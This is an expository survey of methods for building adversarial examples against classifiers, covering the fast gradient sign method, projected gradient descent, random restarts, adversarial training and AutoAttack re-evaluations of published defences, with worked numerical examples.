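# Gradient-based and local-search methods for generating adversarial examples on continuous and discrete features

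## Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a trained classifier gives the wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It takes a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the count of each word in an email, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The attacker changes only the input, not the program. Finding the right change is an optimisation problem in which the attacker searches the permitted changes for the one that shifts the scores furthest towards a wrong answer, or for the smallest one that produces a wrong answer.

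The attacker's changes must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Take an original input x, a measure D of how far two inputs differ, and a small bound ε (epsilon). An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. This definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the input really shows. The feasible set contains all the altered inputs that the attacker may use. A small distance is not always the right limit, since an attacker can change a malicious program a great deal as long as it still does its harm. An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker needs a particular wrong answer.

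Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the idea to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave the message readable. In 2013 two groups independently began to use the gradient of the classifier's score to choose what to change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013, came to the method from computer security and tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image classifiers had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify an image differently, expecting to see the object or its background visibly altered, but found changes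 that people could hardly see. They also coined the term "adversarial examples".

An attacker has to search for adversarial examples because random changes are much less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could barely read them, the classifier still labelled 51% correctly. Their adversarial examples reduced its accuracy to zero, with a typical change per pixel about a sixteenth as large.

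### Two ways to write the problem

One standard form fixes the limits and asks for the most damage:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ in the feasible set S(x)

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from y. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this form and mostly takes S(x) to be an L-infinity ball, meaning all inputs in which no feature differs from the original by more than ε.

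The other form fixes the damage and asks for the lowest cost:

minimise c(x′, x) over all x′ that the classifier gets wrong

Szegedy and colleagues used this formulation, with straight-line distance (L2) as the cost. Other common costs are the number of features changed (L0) and the sum of the sizes of all changes (L1). The choice depends largely on the type of feature. If every feature is 0 or 1, any change to a feature has size 1, so a bound on the largest change (L-infinity) either forbids all changes or permits them all, and counting changes makes more sense.

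Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a solver that can determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given ε can also find the smallest ε for which one exists, using binary search.

The minimum-change and maximum-damage forms produce different inputs, though. The adversarial example with the smallest change sits just across the boundary between two classes, and Biggio and colleagues object that a defender can undo it by moving the decision threshold slightly. A serious attacker would go as far past the boundary as the limits allow. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. They argue that the minimum change measures how sensitive a classifier is, while the maximum-damage form is the better test of its security. Li and Vorobeychik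 (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe a compromise in which the attacker minimises f(x′) + c(x′, x), where f is the score for "malicious" and c is the penalty for changing x to x′. A change is then worthwhile only if it lowers f by more than it raises c.

### Why the search needs a number with a slope

The attacker's real goal is either met or not, which makes it awkward to search for. A function that is 0 wherever the classifier is right and 1 wherever it is wrong is flat except for abrupt jumps between the two values. At a point in a flat region, the function's local behaviour gives no information about where the nearest jump might be.

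An attack objective replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the classifier is wrong with a number that changes gradually as the input approaches misclassification. If the objective changes smoothly, it has a gradient, which lists the rate at which the objective rises as each feature increases. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. For a neural network, one backward pass through the layers computes the whole gradient, however many features there are.

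The same attack goal can be expressed as many different objective functions, and they do not all work equally well. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried seven in targeted attacks on a digit classifier, and the size of the change needed varied by a factor of three between the best and the worst. One function, which measured how far the target class's probability fell short of one half, succeeded on 55% of attempts against randomly chosen target classes when used with one method of keeping pixels in range. Another, which compared the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, succeeded every time.

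The probability is difficult to optimise because it is nearly flat where the search begins. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ (one millionth) at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. An attacker has to multiply this objective by roughly a million to get any movement at the start, but the search then overshoots where the gradient is larger. The raw scores rise almost linearly between the same two points. An attack can therefore fail because of its surrogate objective even when adversarial examples exist.

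### The linear case, where one step is enough

In the simplest classifier, each feature has a fixed weight and the score is a weighted sum:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Say the answer is "class A" when s is positive and "class B" when it is negative, and that the attacker has an input of class A. Each feature may move up or down by at most ε. If feature i moves by δᵢ, the score changes by the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. No term depends on any other, so the attacker can settle them one at a time: lower the feature by ε where its weight is positive, and raise it by ε where its weight is negative. Each feature then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and the total drop is

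ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

When the score s(x) is linear and each feature can change by at most ε, a single step that moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score as much as possible. With weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the largest possible drop is 0.35, so an input with a score of 0.3 has an adversarial example but an input with a score of 0.4 does not. The smallest ε that lowers the score to the decision boundary at zero is s(x) divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

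Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with the number of features even though no feature moves by more than ε. In a large image, an attacker can make many tiny changes that all push the score the same way, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by its weight raised the error rate to 99%.

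The best attack depends on the feasible set. If the total amount of change is limited, the attacker should apply all of it to the feature with the largest useful weight. Biggio and colleagues observed this with PDF files, where the features were keyword counts and the attack could only increase them. Against a linear classifier, the search raised one count to its maximum, then moved to the count with the next largest weight. Five to ten additions were almost always enough.

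The linear case is easy because it is convex. A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. A local optimum is a point that no small move improves, and a global optimum is the best point in the whole feasible set. When the attacker minimises a convex function over a convex set, every local optimum is also global, so a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a worse point. Li and Vorobeychik show that if the score is convex, the cost is strictly convex and the features are continuous, their combined objective has exactly one global optimum, and an attacker can compute it in polynomial time (a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem).

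### What neural networks and yes-or-no features take away

Neural networks make the optimisation problem non-convex because their scores pass through many layers of non-linear functions. The resulting surface has many separate peaks, dips and flat regions. To make the problem manageable, Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty instead of requiring the network to predict the target class. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss, and searched for the right weighting. This method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but with a neural network it gives an approximation.

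The attacker can still follow the gradient, most often by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and returns after each to the nearest point of the feasible set. But the method is now a heuristic that often finds good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. The usual precaution is the random restart, which repeats the search from another random starting point and keeps the best result. Li and Vorobeychik note that with finitely many possible inputs, enough restarts will eventually reach the global optimum. This can take exponentially long, though a few restarts were enough in their own experiments. Mądry and colleagues, who ran 100,000 restarts on single images, concede that this does not rule out an isolated peak with a much higher loss.

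An attacker cannot change a binary feature by a small amount, because a word, for example, is either in an email or not. If the classifier is a smooth function, the attacker can still compute its gradient, but following it leads through points that correspond to no email. Biggio and colleagues suggest two solutions. The first is to try every permitted input close to the current one and move to the best, which requires a great many evaluations of the classifier. The second is to use the gradient as a guide and choose the permitted neighbour whose difference from the current input best matches the gradient's direction. Both are forms of local search, which moves repeatedly from the current input to a better one that differs in only one or a few features.

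With discrete features, a local optimum is an input that no single change improves. Two changes together might still improve it, for instance if each of two words looks suspicious alone but the pair looks innocent. Even against a linear classifier, finding the evasion that takes the least effort can be NP-hard when features are binary, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

The distinction between continuous and discrete features is not always sharp. A stored pixel value, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner use a gradient method that treats brightness as continuous, then round the pixel values. If rounding degrades the adversarial example, they repair it with a local search that changes one pixel value at a time.

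### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

Computing a gradient requires knowing the model. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because a black-box attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and try the results on the real target. Biggio and colleagues did this with substitutes trained on only 100 files, and the target classifiers missed the altered samples almost as often as when the attacker had full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences under the white-box assumption, because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

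An optimum in feature space may also be out of reach for an attacker who needs a working object. Feature space is the set of vectors that the classifier takes as input, and problem space is the set of real objects, such as program files, from which those vectors are computed. The two nearly coincide for images, because changing the vector changes the picture, but they can be far apart for files. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) treats the general case, in which the mapping from objects to vectors is neither invertible nor differentiable. An attacker who finds a vector that fools the classifier then has no direct way to construct an object with that vector, and cannot carry the gradient back to the object itself. The attacker has to search among real objects instead, following the gradient only roughly and keeping each object realistic. *Adversarial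 Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) describes the same obstacle for models that analyse program code.

### A success proves something and a failure does not

Anyone can verify an adversarial example, however it was found, by checking that it lies in the feasible set and running the classifier once to confirm that the output is wrong. A failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have stopped at a local optimum, started in a flat region or used a poor attack objective.

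Robust accuracy, the most common measure in the field, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example. A stronger attack can only lower it. As *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) states, the figure from any attack is an upper bound on the share of inputs that are truly safe, and the attack alone does not establish how far below that bound the true share is.

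Early work on PDF malware showed that a detector can seem robust because the attack was poorly suited to it. Biggio and Roli report that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried the most aggressive evasion they could think of against a non-linear detector. It worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they supposed that the detector's non-linearity protected it. But their attack suited linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues then evaded non-linear classifiers by following their gradients, and Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

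Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other classifiers, because their scores were so flat that the gradient attack stopped after a few steps on most files. The attack succeeded once Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards regions with many legitimate files.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works but can only try some of them. An exact solver avoids this problem by either finding an adversarial example or proving that none exists, but it can take prohibitively long. When an exact solver is impractical, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check that needs less computation: altering the defended model so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then running the same attack on it. If the attack misses those examples, its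 failure against the original model is very weak evidence of robustness.

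## Projected gradient descent on image classifiers

Images suit gradient attacks because brightness is nearly continuous and the attacker controls every pixel. Mądry and colleagues worked with two collections of small images. MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each a list of 3,072 numbers. Projected gradient descent (PGD) was already the standard method for large constrained optimisation problems, and earlier researchers had tried versions of it on classifiers. Mądry and colleagues wanted to know how far anyone could trust its results. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

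### One step along the signs

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. A pixel's value goes up by ε if brightening it raises the loss, and down by ε if darkening it does.

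It may seem wasteful to throw away the size of each entry and keep only its sign. But over a short distance the loss changes by roughly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for pixel i and δᵢ is the change to that pixel. This is the sum from the linear classifier again, with slopes in place of weights. The same step is therefore the best one as long as the approximation holds: every pixel moves by its full ε, however small its slope.

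The single step causes many errors even though networks are not linear. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, and another misclassified 87.15% of the altered CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.1. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record, changed how GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, classified one photograph.

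### Many small steps, each followed by a clip

A single large step relies on the slopes at the original image all the way to the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent measures them again after every small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is usually a fraction of ε, and Π, the projection, returns the nearest point of the feasible set. ("Descent" is the textbook term for minimising. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

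Projection onto an L-infinity ball can be computed directly, one pixel at a time. Each pixel must stay within ε of its original value and within the legal brightness range. If a step moves a pixel outside this interval, the attacker resets it to the nearest endpoint, which programmers call clipping. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that clipping is exactly the projection used in optimisation theory.

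Take a picture of two pixels with brightness 0.50 and 0.60, and let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04. Write d₁ and d₂ for the changes made so far. Suppose the loss has risen by

4d₁ + d₂ − 20d₁d₂

and the classifier errs once this rise exceeds 0.35. The slope for the first pixel is 4 − 20d₂ and the slope for the second is 1 − 20d₁, so each slope depends on what has happened to the other pixel. Starting from the original picture, the first three steps go as follows.

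| Step | Slopes before the step | Pixels after the step | Pixels after clipping | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 and 1.0 | 0.54 and 0.64 | 0.54 and 0.64 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 3.2 and 0.2 | 0.58 and 0.68 | 0.58 and 0.68 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 2.4 and −0.6 | 0.62 and 0.64 | 0.60 and 0.64 | 0.360 |

In the third step, the first pixel overshoots its limit of 0.60, and clipping returns it to that value. The second pixel reverses direction, because brightening it stops helping once the first pixel is bright enough. The resulting rise of 0.36 fools the classifier. The fast gradient sign method would have raised both pixels by 0.1, producing a rise of only 0.30, which is too small to fool the classifier. Four more steps of PGD bring the pixels to 0.60 and 0.50 and the rise to 0.50, the global optimum for this ball.

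If the limit is on straight-line distance (L2), it applies to the changes in all the pixels together, and the steepest direction is the gradient itself. The attacker divides the gradient by its length and multiplies by α to get the step. In the example, the first step would move the pixels by 0.039 and 0.010 instead of 0.04 each, since the first slope is four times the second. If the total change is longer than ε, the projection scales the whole change down to length ε.

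*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) bounds how much one projected gradient step can raise the loss. Projection onto a convex set never lengthens a step, so a step of length α before projection raises the loss by at most α‖g‖ + Cα²/2, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C limits how quickly the gradient can change. Where the loss is almost flat, a small step therefore raises it very little, even if the loss is much higher elsewhere in the ball.

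Finally, Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point in the ball, so that each restart is a new attempt. With fixed steps, PGD always follows the same path from the original image, so repeating it from there would add nothing.

### Why the slopes are such a good guide

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value in one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 20-step attack takes 20 of each. Estimating the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image by changing one input value at a time and measuring the loss would take more than 3,000 evaluations per step, or more than 60,000 for the same attack.

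The slopes also stay informative for some distance. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is because people design networks to be easy to train. Common components such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes the network easier to train but also easier to attack.

As in the linear case, the effects of small changes add up across many pixels. If all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 picture had the same size, moving every value in the right direction would change the loss about 55 times (roughly the square root of 3,072) as much as moving each value in a random direction typically would.

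The results of Mądry and colleagues show where near-linearity begins to fail. They allowed each CIFAR-10 colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, to change by up to 8. A large network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. One step of the fast gradient sign method cut this to 32.7%, seven steps of PGD to 4.1%, and 20 steps to 3.5%. Recomputing the gradient a few times therefore fooled the network on most of the pictures that the single step had not.

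### What 100,000 restarts found

PGD is not guaranteed to get anywhere near the maximum loss, because a network's loss is far from concave (convex turned upside down). Some earlier researchers had judged the maximization problem intractable and settled for the one-step approximation. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD repeatedly on the same image.

They began with 20 runs per image, each from its own random point in the ball. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a small number of steps. Then they took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one, until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist the attack. In each case the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers.

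The runs ended at different points. The distances between these end points were about what one would expect between two random points of the ball, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly perpendicular, as random directions are in a space of thousands of dimensions. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss was lower in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the successful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from there would have moved away from them.

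The ball thus seems to contain a great many separate local maxima with similar loss. An attacker does not need to find the highest one if nearly all of them are good enough. However, the evidence is limited to ten images, two datasets of small images, and one ascent method.

Later work is reasonably consistent with these findings. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) ran PGD from three random starts per image against several newer image models. The attack succeeded more often, but the models' ranking by vulnerability did not change. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a wider spread of outcomes from a gradient-free search that changes one randomly chosen value at a time and keeps the change if the attack objective does not get worse. With 1,000 random seeds per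 image, the runs finished at many different objective values, which the paper takes as evidence of many local optima. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues that there are many local optima. It is weaker evidence about how much those optima differ in value, because a search that picks pixels at random can finish at different values just from trying them in a different order.

### The "universal" adversary and its blind spot

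A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Based on the restarts, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would reach a much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that withstood PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They called PGD a universal first-order adversary and compared the idea to cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if it resists every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time.

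Their own tests supported the conjecture. They used PGD to attack their trained networks with two objectives, the ordinary loss and the one that Carlini and Wagner had recommended. Accuracy stayed slightly higher under Carlini and Wagner's objective (94.0% against 93.2% on MNIST, with 40 steps each). Because both attacks used PGD, the test compared objectives but not search methods, so its support for the conjecture was not fully independent.

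The argument still does not rule out an isolated peak in the loss, which a gradient search may never reach. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, the slides for a talk on the same work, Mądry stated as a "key caveat" that the team had verified the reliability of its attacks only from the first-order perspective.

A single pixel is enough to build such a trap. Let d be the change to the pixel, anywhere from −1 to 1, let the loss be

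0.5 · max(0, d) + 2 · max(0, −d − 0.4)

and let the classifier err when the loss exceeds 1. To the right of zero the loss climbs gently and reaches only 0.5 at the edge. Between −0.4 and 0 it is completely flat. To the left of −0.4 it climbs steeply, passes 1 at d = −0.9 and reaches 1.2 at the edge. Adversarial examples therefore exist, but PGD from the original image (d = 0) never finds one. Depending on the slope that the software reports at the corner, the search either stays where it is or goes right.

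A random start succeeds if it lands to the left of −0.4. That stretch is 0.6 long out of a total of 2, so the probability is 0.3, provided the search takes enough steps to reach the edge. Ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so at least one succeeds with probability about 0.97. The final losses would also reveal the trap, because half the runs would end at 0.5, a fifth would stay at 0 and the rest would reach 1.2. Mądry and colleagues saw no such split in their clusters of final losses.

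In more dimensions the warning can disappear. Suppose the attack works only if ten such pixels all start on the correct side. Each start then succeeds with probability 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, and 100,000 restarts would miss the adversarial example more often than not. A narrow cluster of final losses is therefore good evidence about the peaks that most starting points lead to, but weak evidence about a peak that very few lead to.

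### Step sizes and the path of an attack

The attacker must choose PGD's step size and number of steps, and much recent work deals with these choices. Tao and colleagues rewrite the sign-based step for pixel i as an ordinary gradient step, with the gradient gᵢ multiplied by α/|gᵢ|. As the search nears a maximum, |gᵢ| shrinks and the multiplier grows to match, so the pixel still moves by the full α and cannot settle. Sign-based steps of fixed size may therefore fail to converge even on a concave loss.

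Their simplest remedy, known as AdaGrad, divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its past sizes and shortens the steps over time. On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of web pictures, it raised the success rate from an already high 98.7% to 99.8% against the network whose gradients the attack used.

Step rules seem to matter more when an attacker computes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that examples transferred this way from a basic fixed-step attack succeeded 37.1% of the time with two steps but only 15.5% with 20. Their own rule, which never lets a pixel's multiplier grow, made transfer more successful and more stable. The momentum attack they started from already succeeded every time against the original network.

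Both papers prove that their methods converge, but only for a concave loss, an assumption they justify by arguing that the ball is small. The restart study casts doubt on this assumption, because Mądry and colleagues found that the loss dips along the straight line between two maxima, which cannot happen if the loss is concave.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, reduced computation by stopping PGD when it starts to cycle. Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current point, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever. They often saw this happen on the boundary of the ball, where the gradient points towards a peak outside. Each step overshoots to one side of the best permitted point, clipping brings the search back into the ball, and the next step overshoots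 to the other side.

They therefore stopped each run as soon as the attack returned to an earlier point or the classifier made a mistake. This gave the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 steps, and the attack needed about 90% fewer steps on four of five ImageNet models. On two CIFAR-100 models, the attack rarely cycled, and the number of steps fell by under 2%. When PGD succeeded, it took a median of two or three steps on each of the 12 defended models.

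Doldo and colleagues also used the saved steps for new random starts on seven CIFAR models. Robust accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points on each, again as one would expect if most peaks are about equally high. A fixed step size also did better than an automatic step-size rule on five of the seven models.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined whether the path of an attack gives information that the final accuracy does not. The study is small, with one researcher, one compact type of network and one dataset, Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. Durgule trained one network to resist changes of up to 0.1 and another to resist changes of up to 0.2. Their average losses after 20 steps of PGD were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies under attacks with ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves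 are a poor guide to robustness, and that the number of steps before the first error distinguishes the models better.

The similarity of the two networks' loss curves is unsurprising, because Durgule recorded them under attacks with ε = 0.1, where the networks had nearly the same robust accuracy (73.0% and 75.3%). The experiment does show that a network's robust accuracy can be high at one bound and collapse at twice that bound.

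### Adversarial training

The main use of PGD is in defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over x′ in S(x) ]

where θ stands for the weights of the network and the average runs over the training data. The inner problem is the attacker's and the outer one is the developer's. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD from a random start, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their original labels. One start per image is enough, because the image comes round again later in training and gets a new one.

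Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an earlier version that used the fast gradient sign method and gave equal weight to the loss on the original images and the loss on the altered ones. The error rate of their MNIST network on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher.

Lowering the loss at one bad point may not lower the worst loss in the ball, since a new worst point might appear elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues address this with Danskin's theorem, from optimisation. If x′ is a true maximum of the inner problem and the loss is smooth in the weights, then a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss at x′ most steeply also lowers the maximum. Neither condition quite holds, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. The team expects training almost never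 to hit a kink exactly. They also argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so training makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not guarantee anything about maxima that PGD never finds.

The strength of the attack used in training strongly affects how robust the network becomes. When Mądry and colleagues trained their large CIFAR-10 network on one-step examples, it correctly classified 95.1% of such examples and 90.3% of unmodified images, but 0.0% of PGD examples. The network had learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that a single step produces.

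Training against stronger attacks takes longer, since seven steps of PGD add seven forward and backward passes to each weight update. Developers have therefore kept returning to single-step training, known as fast adversarial training. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe its characteristic failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD during training but stays robust to the single-step attack. They keep the single-step attack but replace the training loss on the altered image with an upper bound on that loss. *SORA* (2026) instead adjusts the attack, setting the size of the single step according to how closely the gradient at the altered image agrees with the direction of the step.

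Robust networks also need to be larger. The smallest MNIST networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiments classified digits accurately after ordinary training, but after PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. PGD training lowered the large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unmodified images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

The best networks' accuracy was measured under increasingly strong white-box attacks. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

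| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one start (40 steps for MNIST, 7 for CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps and 20 restarts for MNIST, 20 steps for CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The paper's headline claims of more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under attack come from these results. The single-step attack alone cut the accuracy of an MNIST network with ordinary training from 99.2% to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

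The MNIST column also shows that restarts matter more than one would expect from the tight clusters of final losses. With 40 steps, going from one start to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. If an image is already close to being misclassified, reaching a slightly higher local maximum of the loss can be enough to misclassify it. The number of steps also matters because 40 steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.4, while the permitted interval may be 0.6 wide. With 100 steps, the attack can cross the whole interval. Later attacks lowered the accuracy figures for both datasets further.

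Mądry and colleagues examined the MNIST network and found that only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active. Each rescaled the image and set every pixel below some threshold to zero. This is a sensible defence when the digits are almost pure black and white and no pixel may change by more than 0.3, because it removes small changes to dark pixels. But when the team built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

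The thresholds also make another of their results harder to interpret. They report that the same network kept quite good accuracy against PGD under an L2 limit, even for changes large enough to confuse a person. An L2 limit allows a few pixels to change by much more than 0.3, which can push them over the threshold. But below the threshold the filter's output is constant, so its slope is zero, as on the flat stretch of the one-pixel trap, and PGD can't tell from the gradient through these filters that such a change would help.

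## Defences that withstood projected gradient descent and then failed

A network whose gradients don't help an attacker can score well against PGD even if there are adversarial examples close to its inputs. By 2020 researchers had broken so many published defences that it was hard to judge a new one without an independent test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with a fixed set of four attacks they named AutoAttack. They used the same settings for every model.

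Of these models, 49 always gave the same output for the same image. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of them, 13 by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. On the remaining model it came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's developers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation (180 restarts of 200 steps each). Six other models used some randomness. Croce and Hein tested three of them at two limits, and all nine results were lower than the papers had claimed. The smallest differences may mean little, because some papers had used only part of the test set.

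The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues held up fairly well. Its robust accuracy was 44.04% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.8% under the strongest PGD attack in the original paper. Croce and Hein list its published figure as 47.04%. Several newer defences that had been presented as the best available were much less robust than this network. The defences that did better were all variants or refinements of adversarial training.

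### A step size that never shrinks

Croce and Hein blame two parts of the standard attack, its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Fixed steps can overshoot a peak and cycle around it, so the search may miss an adversarial example. Suppose changing one pixel by d raises the loss until d = 0.05 and lowers it after that, and the classifier errs only when d is within 0.005 of the peak. Starting from d = 0 with steps of 0.04, PGD alternates between 0.04 and 0.08, so taking more steps does not help. With steps of 0.02 it alternates between 0.04 and 0.06, but with steps of 0.01 it reaches 0.05.

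Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's replacement, does the halving automatically, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. The first steps have size 2ε, the full width of the ball, which lets the search cross the feasible set quickly. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the attack objective. It also does so if it kept the step size unchanged at the previous checkpoint and has found no better point since. After each halving, the search continues from the best point found so far.

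In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The search therefore explores in long stretches at first and refines in shorter ones later. If it halves the step size at each of the first six checkpoints, the step size after step 87 is ε/32.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD, using the same momentum in both, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They ran PGD with seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. Its loss levelled off too low at every step size, and Auto-PGD reached a higher loss for any number of steps from 25 to 1,000.

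The effect on robust accuracy was modest, though. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD when both maximised cross-entropy. When Croce and Hein also replaced cross-entropy with their own objective, the average under Auto-PGD fell to 48.53%. Changing the objective therefore lowered accuracy several times as much as changing the step rule, which fits Doldo and colleagues' later finding that a well-chosen fixed step can match or beat an automatic one.

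### Why a very confident network has no gradient

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The network computes its probabilities from raw scores, called logits. With logits z₁ to z_K and correct class y, the loss is

−log p_y = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

and its gradient with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over all wrong classes i

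When the network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so all the multipliers in this formula are close to 0 too. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the multipliers are about 0.133, 0.117 and 0.016 in size. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the network's decision on any image, but it reduces the probability of the second class to e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero, so the whole gradient becomes exactly zero.

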